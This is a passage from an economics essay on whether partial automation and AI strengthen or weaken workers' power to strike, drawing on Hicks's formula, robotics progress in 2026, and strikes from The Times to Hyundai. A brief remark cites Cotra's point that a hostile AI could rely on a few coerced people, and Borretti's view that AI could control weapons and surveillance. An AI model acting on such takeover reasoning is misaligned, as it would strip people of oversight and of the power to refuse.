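3. The group's wages are a small part of the product's cost. If plastering is 3 percent of the cost of a house, a 50 percent raise for plasterers adds only 1.5 percent.
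4. Other suppliers will accept much less when business falls. If bricklayers have nowhere else to go, they may work for lower pay, which leaves more money for the plasterers.

Marshall also recognized limits to the plasterers' power. Builders may find people outside the trade who can plaster tolerably well, and buyers may settle for houses with less plaster. Employers bear the cost of a strike first, but they shift much of it to other workers by dismissing them or cutting their pay. So the plasterers' gains from a successful strike may come partly at the expense of bricklayers.

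Economists have argued for decades about the third condition, that a small share of costs helps. John Hicks showed in 1932 that it is not always true. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give a simple version of Hicks's formula, which applies when employers can buy as much as they want of other inputs at a fixed price:

λ = σ + (η − σ)κ

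When the group's wage rises by 1 percent, employers cut their use of its work by λ percent. A group with a low λ can therefore demand more without losing many jobs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the same quantity as s in the production formula. Sales fall by η percent when the product's price rises by 1 percent, and κ is the group's share of costs.

Hicks's formula adds two effects of a 1 percent rise in the group's wage. The product's price rises by κ percent, so sales fall by ηκ percent. The group's work also becomes about 1 − κ percent more expensive compared with the average input, so employers use σ(1 − κ) percent less of it for each unit they make.

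Suppose a group is hard to replace (σ = 0.2) and η is 1. If its wages are 5 percent of costs, λ is 0.24, and a 10 percent raise eliminates 2.4 percent of its jobs. If its wages are 60 percent of costs, λ is 0.68, and the same raise eliminates 6.8 percent. Now suppose the group is easy to replace (σ = 1.5) and customers are less sensitive to price (η = 0.5). Then λ is 1.45 if its wages are 5 percent of costs and 0.90 if they are 60 percent, so the group is in a weaker position with the smaller share. A small share of costs helps only if η is greater than σ, which means customers can give up the product more easily than employers can replace the group.

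It is harder to see why a large share should protect workers who are easy to replace. Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, called the debate over the rule very confused. Saul Hoffman, an economist who had taught the subject for nearly thirty years, admitted he had no explanation when students asked for one, and found that the usual textbook explanation describes a different situation. For example, if one group of workers makes almost all of a product, employers have very little else to use in the group's place, so it loses jobs mainly when customers stop buying.

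Chirinko and Mallick also question the first condition. Hicks treated a group's share of costs as constant, but the share changes with wages unless σ is 1. When they correct for this, easier substitution no longer always makes a group weaker. The exception arises only when a change in σ also changes the group's share of costs, so if two groups have the same share now and are otherwise equal, the one that is easier to replace is still weaker.

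These rules suggest that partial automation can help the few workers it leaves in place. If a port automates everything except crane repair, the mechanics' pay may be a tiny part of its costs. If nobody else can do the repairs, the port can afford to double their pay, and might well do so to avoid a strike.

Making up a small share of an employer's costs helps workers mainly in disputes about pay, because a raise for a small group costs the employer little. A government that agrees to hold free elections gives up just as much whether fifty people or five million demanded them. A port's mechanics would therefore need to do enormous damage to win free elections, however small their share of the port's costs.

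### Keeping a job but losing leverage

In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti (2026) argues that people could lose their leverage without losing their jobs. Today, truck drivers can halt the economy and police officers can stand back while a protest topples the government. Borretti thinks this power to withdraw their labor limits how badly the powerful can treat everyone else.

Borretti then considers a forecast by the economist Alex Imas. As machines make goods more cheaply, Imas expects jobs to move to a "relational sector", where customers value the human element itself. It includes care, education, therapy, hospitality, crafts and the arts. Borretti grants that this could prevent mass unemployment, but he says that nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters, boutique fitness instructors, personal chefs or craft brewers went on strike.

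Borretti concludes that a group has a say in politics if it can fight or do work that others need, and can also coordinate:

Power ⇔ (Violence or Work) and Coordination

Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were poor, illiterate and scattered, so they could not act together. Soviet citizens did essential work and could read, but surveillance and censorship prevented them from organizing. In Borretti's future, people might be educated and in constant contact, but they would have nothing essential to withhold. He also expects AI to make surveillance far more effective and to control the weapons, so people could neither organize nor fight.

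The argument is convincing about podcasters but less so about care work. Imas's list also includes nurses, teachers and childcare workers, and a long strike by nurses would leave sick people without treatment. Nurses' leverage depends on how much the government minds that. An elected government would probably mind very much. A government that needed neither its citizens' votes nor their work would have less reason to give in, because the strike would do it less damage.

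Childcare workers have a similar problem, because their leverage depends partly on what other people's work is worth. If they strike, parents have to stay home. That is serious if the parents run the electricity grid, but it matters much less to the government or the economy if the parents are all craft brewers.

Borretti considers the objection that if service work gives people less leverage, countries should have become more authoritarian as their economies shifted toward services, but the opposite happened. He replies that the material part of an economy is equally vital whether services make up 5 percent of the economy or 95 percent. France's economy is about 80 percent services, but strikes in the other 20 percent can still paralyze the country. On this view, office workers have been free-riding on the ability of truck drivers and dock workers to shut the country down.

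The calculation above partly supports this reply, because a total stoppage of essential work can be just as damaging after most jobs have moved elsewhere. But Borretti himself doubts that the reply can be tested. It implies that countries might stay democratic until machines had replaced everybody in material work, and only then become authoritarian, so nothing that happens before then could prove it wrong. Strikes can show whether a shrinking group of workers can still halt a country, but even if it can, that may not be why the country is democratic.

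Borretti also lists ways his prediction might fail. AI progress might stall, which he ranks as the least likely, or AI and people might remain good at different things. In either case, his argument about France implies that people keep their leverage if the work left to them includes enough of the material work that everything else depends on.

### Essential work that machines could not do in late 2026

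If AI progress had stopped in late 2026, most of the activities on Restrepo's list of possible bottlenecks would still have needed people. The list includes producing energy, delivering goods, housing, decision making and national security, where a government needs obedience as well as work. But machines were already taking over some of the jobs people usually cite when they discuss the power of strikes.

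AI had advanced furthest in work done on computers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the accuracy of AI agents on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from about 12 percent to 66.3 percent in 2025. That was within six percentage points of human performance. Models improved considerably during 2026. Firms were still adopting them, so the damage from a strike by analysts or administrators would probably have kept falling for years even without further progress.

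Machines were also good at moving through the world. At the start of 2026, thousands of self-driving trucks from Caterpillar and Komatsu were hauling ore in remote mines with very little human oversight (Rivière and Denain, *Where Autonomy Works*, 2026). By October, driverless freight trucks were using public roads in Texas, some with no backup driver (Mogg, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, 2026). Kodiak still carried a safety observer between Dallas and Houston but planned to remove the observer by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026).

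This weakens Borretti's reply about France, which relies on truck drivers. A plateau would not save most long-haul driving jobs if the existing technology works on the main highways and companies only need time to buy more trucks. Drivers might keep the difficult local routes. People would also have to load, unload and repair the trucks, and a strike by those workers might do as much damage as a drivers' strike would have.

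Handling objects is much harder for robots than getting around. Rivière and Denain explain that being ten centimeters off course is no trouble for a robot crossing a room but is too large an error for one reaching for a glass. Robots do well at picking up goods in warehouses because companies can design the building around them. Even there, Amazon's Vulcan robot alerts a person when it cannot handle an item, and an employee has to bring Boston Dynamics' Stretch to the container it will unload. Robots could not yet assemble a simple piece of furniture, and none had attempted to connect all the cables inside a computer case.

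Factories were in a similar position. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), the world had five million industrial robots in 2025, but the great majority repeat a fixed routine or rely on a remote operator. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes newer robots on trial in Chinese clothing factories. Their maker, Aitu, says that with one type of product and fabric, they successfully separate pieces of fabric 97 percent of the time. Its general manager said that they "are still unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement", and expected robots to begin working together across several tasks on a large scale between 2028 and 2030.

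Most repair and construction work happens in places not designed for robots. The best evidence on how robots cope with unfamiliar places comes from housework, which has little to do with economic growth. Salvador reports that robots from the company Figure completed 56 percent of their trials tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never seen. An otherwise similar system, trained without Figure's data on human behavior, completed 9 percent. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark built around 1,000 household activities, the best team completed 12.4 percent of its tasks, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. Figure's results are not comparable with the benchmark's, because Figure trained its robots for the three chores it tested. But an electrician who failed nearly half of all jobs would struggle to stay employed, and most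 electrical faults are harder to deal with than these chores.

Electricity and communications would therefore depend on people for repairs. Rivière and Denain describe robots that inspect power lines, undersea cables and the insides of boilers. Robots are good at the moving and looking that inspection requires, but repair requires hands. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee mentions people who climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. After a plateau in late 2026, machines might find most of the faults in a power grid but be unable to fix them.

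Housing would also need people. Rivière and Denain found robots doing single steps such as bricklaying and demolition, but building sites are much harder to automate than warehouses because they change constantly. AI has made some builders scarcer. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that construction workers on American data centers earn about 32 percent more than those on other projects, and that the country will need about 300,000 additional electricians over the next decade. If these electricians all refused to work on data centers, AI companies would struggle to expand.

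Chipmaking depends on workers' knowledge as well as their manual skill. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies could train AI on this knowledge, or that AI might become good enough at experimenting to rediscover it. Under a plateau, only the first seems likely, and only where existing methods can learn the work.

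Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, from miners to power-plant staff. There were far too few robots to replace them. Counterpoint Research estimates that manufacturers shipped just over 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places like theme parks and shops. Specialized robots matter more than humanoids in most industries, but they usually need people nearby. Lee expects firms to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and hire a person to do the rest. Since a mine in Chile needs that person in Chile, the remaining workers would be spread all over the world.

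An economy could need tens of millions of people without needing any particular one of them. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes the decisions and people wear cameras and follow its instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. A total stoppage would be as damaging as ever, but an employer could replace a striking technician with almost anyone willing to follow instructions. Even if AI stopped improving, it might be able to guide a beginner through many routine repairs, which would weaken skilled workers' leverage even though people would still do the physical work.

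The number of people needed also affects how likely a strike is to hold. Cotra points out that if AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a hostile AI could rely on a few willing or coerced people. Likewise, if 10,000 people are enough to keep the power on, a hostile government facing a strike by millions has to persuade or force only those 10,000 to work.

### Stockpiles, emergency crews and unattended machines

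A stoppage rarely does all its damage on the first day. Employers can use up their stocks, and managers or soldiers may be able to do some of the strikers' work. If a country has enough fuel in storage for S days of normal use, and emergency crews can maintain a fraction m of normal deliveries, the stock lasts

T = S / (1 − m) days.

During a strike, a reserve that holds 20 days of fuel at normal use will last 33 days if emergency crews can keep up 40 percent of deliveries, and 100 days if driverless trucks help them keep up 80 percent. Strikers who can afford to stay out for 60 days would cause a shortage in the first case, but in the second they would run out of money before the country ran out of fuel. Partial automation can therefore defeat a strike by delaying the damage, even if the country still needs the strikers in the long run.

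Nobody can stockpile services that people need at a particular moment, such as ambulance journeys or air traffic control, and storing enough electricity to run a country for weeks would be extremely expensive. Workers who provide such services can do damage within hours by striking, so they need much smaller savings to hold out than workers whose product sits in a warehouse.

Repair crews are a more complicated case because most machines keep working for a while without them. Cotra, in an essay on self-sufficient AI, notes that without people, AI systems would need constant maintenance and repair just to avoid powering down. How long they would last depends on the machines. Rivière and Denain report that a robot made by DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins over 24 hours without human help. The best four-legged robots run for at most two hours before they need charging.

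How much machines depend on one another also makes a big difference. Suppose that each machine has a 1 percent chance of breaking down on any given day, and nobody repairs them. If the machines work separately, like trucks in a fleet, about half of them will still be running after 69 days. If a production line needs 100 of them to work at the same time, it has only a 37 percent chance of getting through the first day. A strike by mechanics would therefore be slow to hurt a trucking company but could close a factory that relies on such a line almost immediately, unless the factory had spare machines.

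Strikers can also lose leverage over time. Marshall limited his example of the plasterers to a short period, in which builders could not make larger adjustments. Given longer, an employer can train new people, redesign the product or buy more of the existing machines. After a plateau, the employer could not wait for a better machine but would still have these other options. A strike is most dangerous after stocks run out and before replacements are ready. For warehouse loaders, that period may never come, because a firm could train new ones in a few days. For the engineers who keep a chip factory running, it could last for years, although large stocks of chips might delay the strike's effects for months. The crews who repair high-voltage lines are in a stronger position than either, since their work takes years to learn and a power cut affects a city immediately.

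## Strikes in trades that were partly automated

Partial automation should increase the damage some workers can do by striking, if nobody can quickly replace them. Dockworkers, printers and air traffic controllers have tested this, because machines took over much of their work decades ago while people kept doing the rest. Since 2023, screenwriters and car workers have also bargained over AI and robots that could not yet do their jobs.

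### Docks

Before the 1960s, gangs of dockworkers moved most cargo by hand. Once shippers packed their goods in standard containers, a crane could lift in minutes what had taken a gang hours. In *The Box* (2006), a history of the container, Marc Levinson reports that employers on the Manhattan docks used about 90 percent less labor in 1976 than in 1964, though part of the work had moved across the harbor to New Jersey.

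The West Coast dockworkers' union bargained over the new machines before most of them arrived. Its leader, Harry Bridges, believed the union could delay the machines but not stop them. In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the union gave up rules that had forced employers to use more men than they needed. The employers agreed to pay about $29 million over five and a half years, mostly for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and to lay off none of the roughly 15,000 fully registered men. The employers saved far more than they paid, but the registered men kept their jobs.

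The union also kept its ability to close the ports. By 2002 it had about 10,500 members on the docks, who handled far more cargo than the larger workforce of 1960. When employers locked them out that autumn, all 29 West Coast ports stopped for ten days, until the president obtained a court order to reopen them.

News reports overstated the damage this did. They put the cost at $1 billion a day or more, but much of that was the value of goods that arrived late. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that a one-week closure of the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach would cost the economy $65 million to $150 million a day.

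On the East and Gulf coasts, a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), struck for three days in October 2024. Its ports take in 45 percent of American imports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dockworkers across East and Gulf coasts reach six-year contract*, and even this short stoppage caused a shortage of bananas. The union wanted a 77 percent raise over six years and a ban on automation, including machines that still need some human help. It won a 62 percent raise, which takes base pay from $39 an hour to $63 and puts these dockworkers among the best-paid manual workers in the country, Reuters reported.

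The employers had offered a raise of nearly 50 percent before the strike, so striking may have added only about 12 percentage points, or $4.70 an hour by the end of the contract. Even so, the extra raise would take about five weeks at the final rate to make up the $936 each striker lost by missing three eight-hour days.

The dockworkers gained less on automation. They went back to work before that question was settled, and the two sides reached an agreement on it only in January 2025, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* (2025). The contract still forbids fully automated terminals but lets employers install some partly automated equipment, so it can fairly be described as a gain for either side. The union's announcement, *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025), lists "Protections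 Against Automation" among the gains. The trade press described the same terms as a win for employers, who got "limited automation rights," according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. Nearly 99 percent of the members who voted approved the contract, which runs until September 2030.

Dockworkers are the best evidence that a workforce can shrink a great deal and still keep strong bargaining power, but their situation is unusually favorable. A port cannot move to another country, ships that divert to another coast soon overload its ports, and an inexperienced crane operator can kill people.

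### The same newspaper in 1979 and 1986

By the 1970s, journalists could use computers to type their stories straight into the typesetting system. Until then, printers had retyped every word on machines that cast lines of metal type. The computers made most of this work unnecessary, although people still had to write the stories, run the presses and deliver the papers.

The owners of The Times of London tried to introduce computer typesetting in 1978. The printers refused to let anyone else do the typing, so the owners closed The Times and the Sunday Times for almost a year to force them to agree. This cost the owners about £40 million, and when the papers reappeared in November 1979, only printers were allowed to use the keyboards. American newspapers were already using the technology, but the owners couldn't benefit from it because they had nobody to operate it.

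Rupert Murdoch's company, which bought both papers in 1981, prepared more carefully. It secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London and, with the help of the electricians' union, recruited several hundred people to run it. It then demanded a contract that ruled out strikes, while the printers' unions asked for guaranteed jobs. In January 1986 about 5,500 printers and other staff went on strike, and the company dismissed them all. Most of the journalists agreed to work at Wapping in return for a raise and typed their own stories. A road haulage firm delivered the papers, so railway workers could not hold them up.

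The strikers picketed for a year without stopping the papers. British law then allowed an employer to dismiss strikers as long as it dismissed all of them, and laws passed since 1980 had restricted picketing and most sympathy strikes. When the largest of the printers' unions told its members elsewhere not to handle the company's papers, a court fined it and seized its funds. The unions gave up in early 1987. Their members received some compensation but did not get their jobs back.

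Computers made the printers' defeat in 1986 possible, but the owners in 1978 had access to much the same computers and lost. In 1986 the company also had a working plant, a trained replacement workforce, its own distribution and more favorable laws. It still needed journalists to do the work that computers could not, and the strike could have succeeded if most of them had refused to cross the picket line.

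New York's printers settled early and did much better than London's, who had almost no bargaining power left by 1986. In 1974 the New York union agreed to let The New York Times and the Daily News automate typesetting, and some 1,800 printers received guaranteed jobs until retirement. Like Bridges, they gave up their power to block the machines while employers would still offer something in return.

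### Air traffic controllers

Computers had also taken over part of air traffic control by 1981. They tracked aircraft on radar and displayed each flight's identity and altitude, while controllers decided where the aircraft should go. On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 of the roughly 17,500 American controllers went on strike. They wanted a $10,000 raise, a 32-hour week and earlier retirement. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed more than 11,000 of them.

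The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept many flights operating without replacing all the strikers at once. This weakened the strikers' position, which should have been strong because air traffic control can't be stored and training a new controller takes years. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 from the military took over, and airlines cancelled many flights at the busiest hours so that fewer people could handle the rest. Airline pilots kept flying, and about half of all flights operated on the first day and roughly three-quarters within days.

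The government could therefore hold out much longer than the controllers had expected. It also had a lot to lose by giving in, because federal employees had no right to strike and a victory for the controllers would have encouraged other public workers to strike too. In Gallup's polling, 59 percent of Americans approved of how Reagan handled the strike and 30 percent disapproved. The government revoked the union's bargaining rights that October.

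The air traffic controllers' strike failed mainly because of poor organization and planning, and automation played a minor part. Experienced people replaced the strikers, and the radar computers only made their job easier. After the strike, the FAA planned to use automation to reduce its need for controllers, but it abandoned much of its main project in 1994 after enormous cost overruns, and the country still relied on human controllers in 2026.

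Those controllers can still cause trouble. On January 25, 2019, after weeks without pay during a federal shutdown, ten controllers at two centers stayed home sick, though no union had called a strike. The FAA briefly stopped flights into LaGuardia Airport in New York, and the shutdown ended the same day. Political pressure to end it had been growing for other reasons, so the absences don't fully explain why it ended. But they disrupted the government more than one might expect from so few people. The FAA was short of controllers and had no large reserve of supervisors to send in, and the president could end the disruption by reopening the government, which most people wanted anyway.

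### Writers, actors and generative AI

About 11,500 Hollywood writers went on strike in May 2023 and stayed out for 148 days. At the time, AI could write a passable scene but not a script that a studio would film. The writers could halt new scripts immediately, but studios had a stock of finished shows, so audiences took months to notice. Actors also went on strike in July, which stopped most filming.

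The writers first proposed that studios not use AI to write or rewrite scripts. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology instead, as VICE's *The Hollywood writers strike is over and yes studios can use AI* recounts. The final contract was a compromise under which AI cannot count as a writer and studios cannot treat AI output as source material, according to VentureBeat's *Hollywood writers strike ends with first ever protections against AI* (2023).

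This second rule protects writers' pay. A studio usually pays less for a rewrite than for an original script, so without the rule it could have generated a poor draft with AI and paid a writer the lower rate to fix it. With the rule, the writer gets credit and pay as if the draft did not exist, so the studio saves very little by generating one. According to LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, a studio cannot require writers to use AI, though they may choose to with the studio's consent. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts.

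The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the studios renegotiated the contract in 2026 without a strike, after about three weeks of talks. Members approved the deal with 90.4 percent of the votes, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). According to the guild's summary, the deal preserves all the AI protections from 2023. Companies must also notify the guild if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss paying the writers, but it has no right to refuse the license. On this issue, the writers got something close to the meetings the studios had offered them in 2023.

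The writers' wider position had worsened by then. By the guild's count, television writing jobs had fallen by 42 percent in the 2023–24 season alone. Studios were making fewer shows, and AI probably had little to do with it. Much of the negotiation was about rescuing the guild's health fund, which was in trouble partly because of the lost jobs. Most minimum rates will rise by about 11 percent over four years. The AI clauses only govern how a studio treats the writers it hires, so they don't protect those it stops hiring.

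The actors' contract followed in June 2026, also without a strike. It includes protections against synthetic actors, and more than 90 percent of votes were in favor (Dalton, 2026, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). Only about 19 percent of eligible members voted.

Game companies can use AI to copy a performer's voice or movements, and could use the copy to produce new lines while the performer is on strike. An employer that had already recorded its workers could then lose very little when they walked out. In 2025, after a strike of nearly a year, video game performers won a contract that lets them withdraw their consent to such new material during a strike. Clear cases of employers using AI to keep work going through a strike are hard to find, but these performers evidently thought it likely enough to bargain over.

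### Car plants and chip factories

The largest dispute over robots in 2026 was at Hyundai Motor in South Korea. In modern car plants, robots already do most of the welding, while people do much of the final assembly. Hyundai's parent group plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at a plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and later in other factories. The union asked for guaranteed employment, and more than 86 percent of its roughly 40,000 members voted to strike (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). It had also said that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea*).

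The union struck for a total of 60 hours in July and August, including its first full-day strike in ten years. Industry sources estimated that Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales, according to Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) gives a lower estimate of just over 1 trillion won. Both figures probably overstate the final damage, since a carmaker can make up some lost production with overtime.

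Workers received a raise of 100,000 won a month, bonuses worth four months' base pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 shares each. Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 technical workers, equal to a little over 1 percent of the union's membership. It promised to share information about its robot plans and to respond to changes in the industry jointly with the union. The union did not get a veto, and Hyundai said the union agreed that robots were essential to the company's survival.

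It is unclear how much the union cared about robots. Lee calls new technology one of the main obstacles to the deal. But 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*, a report from the Korean outlet iNews24, lists the main disputes as pay, bonuses, retirement and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, without mentioning robots. It adds that 61.55 percent of voters, less than half of all members, approved the deal. If the union raised robots mainly to win concessions on other issues, the result is weak evidence of what a determined strike over robots could win.

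Location is a bigger problem for the union. Its members can stop Hyundai's Korean plants but not the one in Georgia, where Hyundai will use the robots first. If the robots work well there, Hyundai could make more of its cars in Georgia before seeking the union's agreement to anything in Korea.

Workers who make computer memory were in a much stronger position, because AI companies were buying all the memory they could get. Samsung Electronics reached a deal with its unions on May 20, 2026, the day before a general strike was due to begin. The leader of its largest union had claimed an 18-day strike would cost 18 trillion won in operating profit, according to 권 (2026), *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*, also from iNews24. Some employees got bonuses of more than $400,000. Unions at SK hynix, Samsung's main Korean rival, didn't strike. A bonus pool of 10 percent of operating profit would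 give each employee there about 700 million won (roughly $500,000), according to an estimate in Nam (2026), *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*.

The workers in these disputes wanted a share of the profits from the AI boom and did not ask for limits on AI. But AI increased the damage they could do by striking, because their work was a bottleneck and demand for everything around it grew. Memory factories are highly automated, each employee tends very expensive equipment, and an idle factory loses money quickly.

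The workers' success also divided them. Samsung's memory workers received the large bonuses, while its phone, television and appliance staff got 6 million won each, and some of them protested. The largest union's membership then fell so sharply that it reportedly lost its majority status (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). Samsung's workers may be less able to act together next time.

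### What separated success from failure

Across these strikes, how quickly employers could restore the work explains more of the results than how much of it was automated.

| Dispute | Who or what could keep work going | Legal position of the strikers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Times, 1978–79 | Nobody | Unions had broad immunity from lawsuits | Printers kept the typing |
| Air traffic control, 1981 | Supervisors and military controllers, within hours | Strike illegal | Mass dismissal |
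| Wapping, 1986–87 | A new plant with staff already in place | Employer could dismiss all strikers | Printers lost their jobs |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Finished shows, for some months | Strike legal | Rules on AI, higher pay |
| East and Gulf ports, 2024 | Other ports, for a small part of the cargo | Strike legal, though the president could seek an 80-day pause | Large raise, some limits on machines |
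| Hyundai, 2026 | Plants abroad, for some production | Strike legal after mediation | Raise, few concessions on robots |

Employers who won had usually prepared substitutes before the strike. In principle, a union can see substitutes such as supervisors or a new printing plant coming and strike before they are ready. Software could be harder to anticipate, because a company that already uses AI for some of its workers' tasks might be able to expand that use in a day. After a plateau in AI capabilities, this would work only for tasks that AI can already do, and strikers would have a much better idea of which tasks those were.

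Controlling a chokepoint helped workers only when they controlled all of it. The dockworkers could close every large port on two coasts. The air traffic controllers ran all of American airspace, but some of them did not strike. The London printers controlled the typing, but once journalists were allowed to do it, the printers no longer controlled anything the company needed.

The law affects how likely a strike is to hold and how much damage it can do. In October 2026, a South Korean court ruled that nine production processes at the drugmaker Samsung Biologics, up from three, must keep running during a dispute (Kim 2026, *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes*). The more damage a stoppage would do, the stronger the case for such an order. Governments could therefore take away much of the leverage that automation gives essential workers by requiring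 them to work.

Whether governments act against strikers depends partly on public opinion. In 2023, Gallup found that 72 percent of Americans sided with the striking Hollywood writers and 19 percent with the studios. In 2024, President Biden could have asked a court to suspend the dock strike for 80 days, but the presidential election was five weeks away, and the White House pressed the employers to raise their offer instead. Reagan had public support when he fired the striking air traffic controllers in 1981. Public sympathy is not enough for a strike to succeed, however. Many people in Britain sympathized with the printers who struck in 1986, but The Times kept publishing without them and the strike failed.

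Workers won money more easily than control over machines. Dockworkers and car workers accepted large pay rises along with weaker terms on automation than they had asked for. A raise costs an employer a known amount, while a ban on machines could cost far more over time, so workers must do more damage to win a ban. Hollywood writers are the main exception, but studios gave up little by granting their AI rules in 2023, because no system could yet replace a writer. For the same reason, if AI progress plateaus, workers might find it easy to win promises about tasks AI still cannot do, but very hard to win back tasks it already does.

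This evidence comes from a handful of disputes, most of them famous because they ended dramatically. A strike costs both sides money, so employers and unions who agree about its likely result have good reason to settle without one. Strikes therefore often happen because one side misjudged, as the controllers did when they underestimated the FAA's preparations. There may be no strikes to study in trades where workers are so powerful that employers always give in, or in trades where workers know they would lose.

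These cases also cannot isolate the effect of automation. Dockworkers might owe their high pay to the container, but they also have a strong union, growing trade and workplaces that employers cannot move. Separating these causes would require comparing similar workers in similar unions whose tasks differed only in how much had been automated. The two disputes at The Times come closest to a controlled comparison, but the technology was almost the same in both, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of automation.

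The strikers also had unions, bank accounts and, apart from the controllers, a legal right to stop work. They asked for pay, shorter hours, secure jobs and rules about machines, so their results are weak evidence of whether a strike could save an election.

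## Whether employers automate the workers they depend on most

Workers who can do great damage by striking give their employer a strong reason to stop needing them. The new printing plant at Wapping is an extreme example, but an employer may not have to build anything, because workers who know that a machine could do their job may ask for less even if nobody installs it. When employers do buy machines, they save the most by replacing the people who cost them the most. Workers who use their leverage to win higher pay could therefore end up losing it, because replacing them would save more. A plateau in AI would limit which workers employers could replace, but it would not end this process.

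### How an uninstalled machine lowers wages

Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Robots or Workers?*, model the threat of replacement. Each quarter, a firm with an unfilled position learns the cost of having a robot do the job. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs the robot. Otherwise it advertises the position and bargains over the wage with any worker it finds. If they cannot agree, the position stays open, and the robot may be cheaper next quarter.

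Leaving out future periods, the bargain comes to

w = u + b(y − u − v)

Here w is the wage, y is what the worker produces, and u is what the worker would have without the job. v is what an open position is worth to the firm, and b is the worker's share of what the worker and the firm gain by agreeing. Leduc and Liu set b at one half.

Suppose a worker produces $400 a day and would have $200 a day without the job. If an open position is worth nothing to the firm, the worker and the firm together gain $200 by agreeing, and an equal split makes the wage $300. If the chance to automate makes the open position worth $100 a day, they gain only $100 and the wage falls to $250, even though the worker still has the job and is as productive as before.

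Leduc and Liu fitted their model to American data from 1985 to 2018. In a summary, *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), they report that labor's share of income in nonfarm businesses fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to 56 percent in 2018. They estimate it would have been about 59.5 percent if automation had stayed at its long-run average, so automation explains about half the fall. That half includes the effect of robots that firms installed, so the threat of automation alone accounts for less.

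The threat is strongest in booms, when workers are scarce and could otherwise demand more. In the 2020 draft, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people varied about 40 times as much as wages did, but only about 9 times as much without automation. A 2023 revision, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, found a much smaller effect, with the ratio's relative volatility falling by 36 percent when automation was removed. The direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than its size.

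In the model, automation also raises employment. Firms create more positions because a robot might fill any they can't find a worker for. Workers can therefore lose bargaining power while unemployment falls, and someone looking only at the number of jobs would miss the loss.

Studies that don't depend on this model also find an effect. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, compared American occupations using survey data and an index of how easily machines could do each one. The threat of automation lowered wages even where firms had not adopted the machines, and it reduced the reward for experience. The effect was larger where unions were stronger. This fits the formula, in which each extra dollar of v lowers the wage by b dollars, so workers with little bargaining power lose little.

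Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found a different pattern in German manufacturing, where exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany with weaker unions. Workers at an average German manufacturing firm receive 79 cents of each extra euro they produce. Strong unions may have more to lose from the threat of automation but may also be better able to stop employers from using that threat.

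In research that appears in National Affairs' *Real Work*, Henrique Basso and Omar Rachedi find that robot adoption makes inflation respond less to unemployment across American metropolitan areas. They think the threat of automation stops workers from using a labor shortage to push up wages.

The threat of automation can limit what workers gain from a strike even when it can't help the employer break the strike. Robots that take a year to install cannot help an employer through a three-month stoppage, so the strike does as much damage as it would without them. But if the settlement makes labor too expensive, the employer can install the robots afterwards. A union could win a large raise and lose most of the jobs two years later.

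### Why automation falls on well-paid work

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) ask which workers firms replace when equally capable people earn different amounts. They define a rent as the amount by which a worker's wage exceeds what that worker could earn elsewhere. Workers may earn rents because a union negotiated higher pay, licensing rules keep competitors out, or an employer pays extra to motivate its staff.

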